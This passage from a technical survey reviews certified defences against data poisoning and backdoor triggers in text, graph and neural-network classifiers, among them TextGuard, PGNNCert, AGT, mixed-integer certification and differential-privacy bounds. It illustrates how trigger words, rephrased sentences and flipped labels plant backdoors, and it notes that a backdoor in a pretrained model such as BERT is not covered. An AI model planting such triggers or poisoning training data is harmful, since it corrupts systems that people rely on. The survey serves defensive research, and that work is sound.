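Text has no fixed columns, because the same word can appear anywhere in a sentence. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) solved this by hashing each word to one of m groups, so that every occurrence of a word, in training or test text, goes to the same group. It trains one model per group on the fragments of the training texts that belong to that group, and each fragment keeps the label of the full text.

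Suppose an attacker adds the word "actually" to many film reviews and labels them positive, so that the trained model will classify a review containing "actually" as positive. The word always goes to the same group, so it can affect only one model, however many reviews contain it. With seven groups and a 6–1 vote, the lead is five, and the prediction is safe against any two trigger words.

Some attacks use a sentence structure as the trigger, for example by turning "the film is full of charm" into "When it comes to this film, it is full of charm". TextGuard sorts the words in each fragment into a fixed order, so rearranging them has no effect, but added words still count. This example adds at least five ("when", "it", "comes", "to" and "this"), so certifying against it takes about 11 groups.

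Using more groups leaves each model very little text. In SST-2, a set of 6,920 short training texts labelled positive or negative, the average text has 19 words. Pei and colleagues tested three, five and seven groups, which can certify against at most one, two and three trigger words respectively. With seven groups, each model gets fewer than three words of an average text, and with 11 groups, fewer than two.

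To cover changes to 1% of the SST-2 texts, DPA would need at least 277 partitions of about 25 texts each, and its certificate still wouldn't cover the trigger. Pei and colleagues found that TextGuard gave a meaningful guarantee with one trigger word and 1% or 10% of the training texts poisoned, while DPA and bagging did not.

They also improved the certified accuracy for a whole test set. The attacker's trigger words fall into the same groups for every text, so the defender can try each possible set of corrupted groups and take the lowest accuracy. With seven groups and three trigger words, there are only 35 sets. Like the collective certificates for bagging, this guarantee covers the accuracy on the test set and not any particular prediction.

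If the attacker also changes labels, TextGuard's certificate, like RAB's, covers the effect of the trigger words but not that of the wrong labels. In the experiments with wrong labels, Pei and colleagues relabelled randomly chosen texts, but an attacker could choose the most damaging ones.

The voting rule works with any learning algorithm, but the models in the experiments all started from BERT, a pretrained language model, so a backdoor already in BERT could affect every vote. Pei and colleagues leave attacks on the model itself to future work.

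TextGuard also has variants without a guarantee, such as one in which each model reads the complete test text. In tests on SST-2 with a word trigger and unchanged labels, the attack succeeded 17.54% of the time against TextGuard and more than 90% of the time against each existing defence without guarantees.

Two later defences for language models use randomized smoothing instead of a split. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) certifies smoothed language classifiers against backdoors, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents another such method.

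### Splitting graphs

A graph consists of nodes connected by edges. Cora-ML, for example, has 2,995 machine-learning papers as nodes and 8,416 citations as edges, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics. A graph neural network does this by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, so an attacker can influence the result by adding edges or nodes.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, divide the edges among S subgraphs and train one model on each. Their method, PGNNCert, has two versions:

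- The edge-centric version hashes the two node numbers of each edge. One changed edge affects one model, but an added node with 20 edges can affect 20.
- The node-centric version treats each edge as two one-way links and sends all links that leave a node to the same subgraph. An added node then affects one model, however many edges it has, while a changed edge can affect two when the task is to classify nodes.

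Both versions use DPA's formula to calculate how many affected models a prediction can tolerate. Li and colleagues report certificates for up to 25 changes when classifying nodes with 50 subgraphs, and up to 30 when classifying whole graphs with 60. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert's accuracy was 68%, compared with 73% for an ordinary network. With 60 subgraphs, the node-centric version had a certified accuracy of 58.8% at 25 changes. On Proteins, a set of 1,113 graphs, the edge-centric version certified 26.0% at ten changed edges, while bagging certified nothing.

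The proof for nodes with altered features needs a restriction that Li and colleagues don't state. It assumes that a node without links can't influence other nodes. But if the altered node is a labelled training example, all the models learn from its features, even where it has no links, so one change can affect every vote. Li and colleagues exclude training nodes when they define insertions and deletions, but not when they define altered features.

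The proof also allows changes only to the trained models, with the test graph fixed, so it doesn't cover triggers. The same rule divides the test graph, which suggests that a count like FPA's could be extended to triggers.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, question how much these models still learn from the graph. A node in Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours on average. Splitting the graph into 50 subgraphs reduces that average to 0.11, so at most about one node in nine has any neighbour left. The models then perform about as well as an ordinary neural network that uses only each node's own features. Changing any number of edges has no effect on such a network, so it needs no certificate against those changes.

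ST-GPA divides the edges, the labels or both into parts, then adds artificial edges and labels to each part. It predicts these using only that part's data, so poison in one part can't spread to another. Without these additions, splitting the labels works badly. When 40% of the Cora-ML nodes have labels, dividing them into 281 parts leaves each part with an average of four labels to cover seven topics. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was only about 40%, compared with about 79% for one ordinary network.

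### Crossing data partitions with feature partitions

The same kind of counting can give a certificate against both arbitrary poisoned examples and triggers. The defender divides the examples into P parts and the features into Q groups, then trains one model on each combination of part and group. With 20 parts and five groups, the defender trains 100 models, each on 5% of the examples and 20% of the features, or 1% of the training data.

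An inserted or deleted example belongs to one part and affects the five models trained on that part. A changed feature in the test input belongs to one group and affects the 20 models that use that group. Seven insertions and one changed feature therefore affect 7 × 5 + 20 − 7 = 48 models, subtracting 7 to avoid counting twice the models affected by both. If all 100 models agree on clean data, the remaining 52 keep the majority, but an eighth insertion would leave only 48.

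In general, a unanimous vote is safe against a insertions or deletions and b changed features if

(1 − a/P)(1 − b/Q) > ½.

This certificate is deterministic, works with any learning algorithm and requires no evasion certifier. It covers changed labels, as well as triggers whose position varies between poisoned examples, because it holds even if the attacker completely controls each poisoned example.

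However, the data per model shrinks quickly. The smallest grids that can cover several attacks on EMBER are shown below, counting each modified program as one deletion and one insertion:

| Modified programs | Trigger features | Parts × groups | Models | Programs per model | Features per model | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 81 × 3 | 243 | 7,407 | 784 | 0.41% |
| 10 | 3 | 71 × 10 | 710 | 8,451 | 235 | 0.14% |
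| 600 | 1 | 4,801 × 3 | 14,403 | 125 | 784 | 0.007% |
| 600 | 3 | 4,201 × 10 | 42,010 | 143 | 235 | 0.0024% |

The last row corresponds to the XBA attack. That row requires 42,010 detectors, each trained on 143 programs and a tenth of the features, to agree unanimously, which is unrealistic. To cover the same 600 programs without a trigger, DPA needs 2,401 models, each with about 250 programs and all the features. A grid can give each model at most about 0.086/(ab) of the data table, so doubling both the number of poisoned examples and the trigger size cuts each model's share to a quarter of what it was.

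The defender can reduce the number of models by training only one on each part of the data and rotating through the feature groups. With 4,812 parts and 12 groups, a changed program can affect two models and a changed feature can affect 401. The XBA attack can then affect at most 1,200 + 1,203 = 2,403 of the 4,812 models, which is just under half. Each model is trained on 125 programs and about 196 features, slightly less than in the full grid, but the full grid needs almost nine times as many models.

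FPA, TextGuard and PGNNCert don't use such a grid. ST-GPA comes closest, since it can divide labels and edges at the same time, but it assumes the attacker can't change node features.

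## Certificates that analyse the learning algorithm, 2019 to 2026

Voting certificates assume that a single poisoned example can make a model give any answer, so certifying a prediction against r changes takes at least 2r + 1 models. A defender who knows how the learning algorithm works can instead certify a single model by calculating how much r changes to the training data could change it. The linear classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues avoids repeated training in this way, because its output is a weighted sum of the training labels. Similar certificates exist for nearest neighbours, decision trees and neural networks, but each works for only one kind of learner.

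### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, inserting, deleting or modifying one training example replaces at most one of the K neighbours that vote on x. If 70 of 100 neighbours have the label "malicious" and 30 "benign", an attacker needs 20 changes to produce a tie, so the prediction has a deterministic certificate against 19 changes.

Triggers are harder to cover, because a trigger changes the distance from x to every training example and could replace all K neighbours without any poisoning. Jia, Liu, Cao and Gong published a nearest-neighbour certificate in a 2021 paper with "backdoor attacks" in its title. However, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists that paper among the works that don't cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the input.

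For decision trees, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) used abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole set of possible inputs at once, to run the tree learner on all the datasets the attacker could produce. Suppose the learner picks the yes-or-no question that misclassifies the fewest training programs, and that the best question misclassifies 10 and the next best 18. One changed program can narrow this gap by two, so the best question stays ahead after three changes. If x falls into a branch with 40 malicious and 10 benign programs, the malicious majority would hold after 14 changes, and the prediction is safe against at least three. To certify more, the defender must also check that the second question leads to the same prediction. The certificate covers changes to the training data but not triggers, which could change the branch x falls into.

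### Intervals around every parameter

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each step takes a batch of training examples, calculates how each parameter affects the error on them (the gradient), and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* introduced Abstract Gradient Training, or AGT, which surrounds each parameter with an interval that contains every value any permitted attack could produce. In each training step, AGT does the following:

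1. For each example in the batch, it bounds the gradient over all parameter values in the current intervals.
2. It calculates wider bounds that also allow the attacker to change the example.
3. It adds up the bounds for unchanged examples, then adds the n largest differences between the two sets of bounds, where n is the number of examples the attacker may change per batch.
4. It moves the ends of each interval by the most extreme updates that these totals permit.

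To classify x, the defender runs it through the network with intervals in place of the parameters. The prediction is certified if the winning label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest possible score.

As an example, a model with one parameter θ gives a program with a single feature x the danger score θx and classifies the program as malicious if the score is above 1. The batch contains two programs with x = 1 and a target score of 2, and two with x = 2 and a target score of 4. The error is half the squared difference between the score and the target y, so each program contributes the gradient x(θx − y). At θ = 0 the four gradients are −2, −2, −8 and −8. Their average is −5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ to 0.5.

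The attacker may raise or lower one target score by up to 1. This changes the gradient by at most 2 and the average by at most 0.5, so θ ends up between 0.45 and 0.55.

In the next step, θ can be anywhere in this interval, so the four clean gradients add up to between −15.5 and −14.5. Changing one target widens this range to between −17.5 and −12.5, so the average gradient is between −4.375 and −3.125. AGT adds the smallest update to the lower end of the interval and the largest to the upper end, so the new interval for θ is 0.7625 to 0.9875.

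No attack can reach these ends. A low θ is further from the targets and therefore gets a larger update, but AGT combines the lowest θ with the smallest update. If the same batch is used at every step, the intervals develop as follows:

| Step | θ without attack | Values an attacker can reach | AGT interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
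| 4 | 1.37 | 1.23 to 1.50 | 1.08 to 1.66 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.68 | 1.12 to 1.94 |
| 6 | 1.64 | 1.48 to 1.81 | 1.08 to 2.21 |
| 7 | 1.73 | 1.56 to 1.91 | 0.98 to 2.49 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.70 to 2.08 | 0.22 to 3.55 |

For a program with x = 1, AGT can certify the answer "malicious" after steps 4, 5 and 6. From step 7 on, it can't certify the answer, although no attack could change it. Each training step shrinks the gap between any two values of θ by a quarter, while the AGT interval grows by a quarter plus a little more for the new poison.

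To cover a trigger, the defender also lets the input vary. If the trigger can change x by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.9 times the lower end of the interval. Only step 5 passes this test, with a lowest score of 1.115 × 0.9 ≈ 1.004. The certificate then holds with certainty for a single model, even when an attacker combines poisoned training data with a trigger.

An attacker who can replace whole examples could produce gradients of any size, so AGT then requires gradient clipping, which shortens every gradient that exceeds a fixed limit. The guarantee also assumes a fixed random seed and a fixed order of training examples, so it does not cover a planted file that pushes later examples into different batches.

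### How far the intervals reach

AGT needs little computation by the standards of this field. Computing the bounds typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, and new predictions require no retraining. But the bounds are loose, for two reasons beyond the one in the example. AGT picks the n most damaging examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. The bounds also tend to loosen exponentially as the network gets deeper.

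In experiments on household electricity use, the baseline network had one hidden layer of 50 units and was trained in batches of 10,000. Wider and deeper networks had looser bounds. A higher learning rate sped up training but also made the bounds loosen faster. Larger batches tightened the bounds, because the same number of poisoned examples made up a smaller share of each batch. On a toy classification task, flipping five labels widened the bounds about as much as making small changes to the features of 200 examples.

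Larger networks were feasible only when most of their parameters stayed fixed. In one experiment, a network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units distinguished normal from abnormal retinal scans. Its first training run left out scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina. A second run adjusted only the dense layer, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and could be poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the drusen scans, the certified accuracy fell below the accuracy the network had before the second run. With pixel changes of up to 0.02, this happened at about 500 altered scans.

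The trigger results were weak. Even with no poisoned scans, a trigger that changed each pixel by up to 0.009 reduced certified accuracy to below 50%. A stronger evasion certifier could improve this, since much of the problem is the trained network's sensitivity to small input changes.

The same work bounds the steering angles of PilotNet, a driving network with four convolutional layers, when an attacker alters the angles in the data used to adjust its dense layers. The bounds worsened as the number of altered angles grew, at a rate that depended strongly on the size of each alteration.

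Against label flips on MNIST, AGT outperformed the linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues only when few labels were flipped, and it never outperformed Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) with 3,000 models. According to *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, interval bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially with many classes.

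### One optimisation problem for the whole training run

In February 2026, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, closed the gap between what AGT can prove and what an attacker can do. They wrote the attack, the training and the final predictions as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains:

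- a yes-or-no variable for each training example, which records whether the attacker changed it, with at most n of them set to "yes";
- the changed features and labels, within the attacker's limits;
- the parameters after every training step, linked by the exact equations for the gradients and updates;
- yes-or-no variables that record which units of the network are active at each step;
- the finished model's prediction for each test input.

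The gradient and update equations use the same θ, so the solver can't combine a low θ with an update that only a high θ would receive. In the one-parameter example, it would find the values in the third column of the table instead of the fourth. The earlier method MIBP-CERT solved a separate problem for each training step and still lost precision between steps.

AGT is sound, meaning every guarantee it gives is true. Like CROWN-IBP, it is incomplete, so it can miss guarantees that exist. The mixed-integer program is sound, and it is also complete if the solver finishes. The solver tracks the most damaging attack it has found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the damage from that attack equals the upper limit, the defender knows the exact worst-case damage and has an attack that causes it. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

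Sosnin and colleagues allowed one hour per problem on eight processor threads. Every model was a single linear layer:

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 80 | 4 | 8 examples replaced |
| Halfmoons (artificial) | 100 | 9 | Flipped labels |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | 50 target values changed by up to 0.5 |

On Halfmoons, the solver found the exact answer only for up to five flipped labels. There are about four million ways to flip at most four of 100 labels, and Sosnin and colleagues' search procedure can handle budgets of about four flips by retraining on every possibility. The solver therefore went little further than brute force here. But brute force isn't possible when the attacker can change features or target values continuously.

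In all these experiments, the incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy, because the datasets were so small that a few changes made up a large share of each batch. The program can also cover triggers if the test inputs become variables, but Sosnin and colleagues only describe this and do not test it.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that a related problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their attacker flips training labels to get one target misclassified. They define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the attacker's label. The attack uses no trigger, and the definition doesn't depend on how the defender trains the classifier.

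The proof translates the vertex cover problem into poisoning. A vertex cover of a network of points and lines is a set of points that touches every line, and finding the smallest one is an NP-complete problem. Each point becomes a training example with a negative label and its own feature. Each line becomes a positive example with the features of its two end points plus one extra feature. The target has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative. The extra feature must then have a negative weight, so a line's example can stay positive only if at least one of its end points has a positive weight, which requires flipping that point's label. For three points joined in a triangle, the attacker must flip two labels.

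The printed proof sketch leaves out the bias, a constant that a linear classifier may add to every score. With all weights at 0.5 and a bias of −1, the points and the target score −0.5, and the lines score 0.5. The attacker then gets the desired answer without flipping anything, whatever the network looks like. Adding enough positive examples whose features are all zero repairs the proof. Their score equals the bias, so the bias can't be negative unless the attacker flips all of them, and the original argument then works.

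Gupta and colleagues get a usable lower bound on robustness by splitting the dataset into parts, solving each part exactly with a mixed-integer program and adding up the results. The sum can't exceed the true robustness, because a classifier that fits the whole dataset must also fit every part. In one dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found that flipping two labels was enough for a "0" to be classified as a "4".

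This robustness figure isn't a certificate for learners that tolerate errors on their training data. Suppose 100 training programs have identical features, and 51 are labelled "malicious" and 49 "benign". No classifier can fit both groups, so an attacker would have to flip at least 49 labels before any classifier could fit them all. But a learner that minimises training errors predicts the majority label, so flipping two labels is enough to change its prediction for a nearly identical new program.

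### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Exact certification becomes easier if the defender can describe the trained model without following every training step. This is possible for extremely wide networks. As the width grows, a network's predictions approach those of a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to each training example. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel, compares how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters.

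If training uses a soft-margin loss, the infinitely wide network behaves like a support vector machine with the output

α₁y₁Q₁ + α₂y₂Q₂ + … + αₙyₙQₙ.

Each label yᵢ is 1 or −1, Qᵢ is the kernel value between x and training example i, and αᵢ is the weight, between 0 and a constant C, that training assigns to that example. The prediction is the sign of the output. Known equations describe the final weights, so the certifier can put these equations into an optimisation problem in place of the training steps.

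*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* applied this idea in 2024 to attackers who change features. These changes affect both the kernel values and the weights. A product of two continuous variables has no exact linear form, so the method uses an approximation that is safe but incomplete. Rose and Oprea's review lists backdoor attacks among those that tangent-kernel certificates cover.

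*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) restricts the attacker to labels, which makes an exact certificate possible. A label is a yes-or-no variable s, and the product z of s with a weight a between 0 and C has an exact description in linear constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≤ a, z ≤ Cs, z ≥ a − C(1 − s).

These force z to be 0 if s = 0 and to equal a if s = 1. The method, LabelCert, gives exact certificates for single predictions and for whole test sets. It can handle only a few hundred labelled examples because the program takes too long to solve with more. Gosch and colleagues note that labels are usually sparse in graphs, so this limit matters less there.

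ScaLabelCert, introduced in the same April 2026 paper as EnsembleCert, removes the slow step by choosing a small C. If 1/C is at least the largest row sum of absolute values in the training kernel, every weight equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction then depends only on the sign of y₁Q₁ + … + yₙQₙ, and the best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side. Suppose the contributions are 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, which add up to 10. Flipping the label behind the 4 lowers the total to 2, and also flipping one behind a 3 lowers it to −4, so the exact radius is one flip.

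This calculation takes little more than sorting a list. It doesn't conflict with the NP-completeness result, because that result allows any linear classifier that fits the labels, while ScaLabelCert fixes a training rule under which flipping one label never changes the weight of another example. Networks trained with a regularised squared error also have outputs that are weighted sums of the labels, so the same method works for them.

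On CIFAR10, ScaLabelCert certified some predictions of a single model against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. The label version of DPA certified none against more than 500. Both used image features that another network had learned without labels. The infinitely wide network trained on these features had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computed a linear function of them. This makes the result closer to a certificate for a linear classifier than to one for an ordinary image network.

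EnsembleCert uses such calculations to improve DPA. Suppose five models vote 4 to 1 for "malicious", and changing the four winning votes would take 6, 9, 12 and 20 flipped labels. DPA assumes that one flip can change a model's vote, so it certifies one flip in total. An attacker must switch two votes to change the result, which takes at least 6 + 9 = 15 flips, so EnsembleCert certifies 14. With more than two classes, it uses a standard knapsack algorithm to find the combination of vote changes that needs the fewest flips.

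The table compares EnsembleCert's results for few and many partitions. It gives the number of flipped labels that half of the correctly classified test images can withstand, for wide networks trained with a strongly regularised squared error:

| Dataset | Few partitions | Many partitions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 219 (10 partitions) | 173 (1,000 partitions) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 partitions) | 82 (1,200 partitions) |

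On MNIST 1/7, a single model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the number of flips where the best ensemble, with ten partitions, had fallen to zero.

These certificates are exact only for infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the output differs from the kernel method's by at most a constant times ln w/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Increasing w from 10,000 to a million shrinks this bound by a factor of less than seven. The certificate holds for a real network only if the defender knows the constant and the margin is larger than the possible difference. LabelCert and ScaLabelCert also assume that the features and the test input are unchanged, so they don't cover triggers.

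### Noise during training

Differential privacy provides a guarantee by adding random noise to the training algorithm. In its simplest form, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Changing r examples can multiply it by at most e^(rε).

Suppose 99% of random training runs produce a model that classifies x as malicious, and ε = 0.1. After 39 changes, the remaining 1% can grow to at most 1% × e^3.9, or about 49%, so "malicious" still has the majority. After 40 changes the limit is about 55%, so the certificate covers only 39.

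As Rose and Oprea recount, Ma and colleagues used this property in 2019 to certify overall accuracy. For example, if an ε-private algorithm with ε = 0.1 has an average error of 10% over many random training runs, five changes can raise that error to at most about 16.5%. Liu and colleagues extended the approach to individual predictions in 2023. According to the May 2026 privacy paper, their analysis can overstate the radius because it doesn't account for an attacker with more examples being able to shift each training step further. The paper therefore compares its own certificates with a corrected version of theirs.

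The 2026 method adds its noise through DP-SGD. It gets tighter certificates by treating each combination of additions and removals separately. With R changes in total, there are R + 1 combinations, from R removals to R additions, and the prediction must be safe against each one.

The experiments adjusted a pretrained ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR10 and MNIST. Batches contained 128 images on average, and the noise had a standard deviation σ of three times the clipping limit. At these settings, the effect of R changed examples is close to a shift between two bell curves of about

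Rγ√T/σ

standard deviations, where γ is the share of the training set in each batch and T is the number of steps. Eight passes over CIFAR10 take 3,125 steps, which gives a shift of about 0.048 per changed example. If 1,000 trained models all agree and there are two classes, the prediction can withstand a shift of about 2.46, or 51 insertions and deletions. DPA with 100 partitions, the ensemble used for comparison on CIFAR10, can cover at most 50. Training for four times as long would halve the radius of the private method.

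As with bagging, the defender has to train many models to estimate the majority vote, but can train them in parallel before deployment and reuse them for new inputs.

The guarantee covers triggers if the defender also adds Gaussian noise to the test image. The squares of the two shifts add, so a trigger as long as one standard deviation of the test noise lowers the radius in the example only from 51 to 47. The models must still agree on the noisy images, and the guarantee assumes that nobody poisoned the ResNet's pretraining data.
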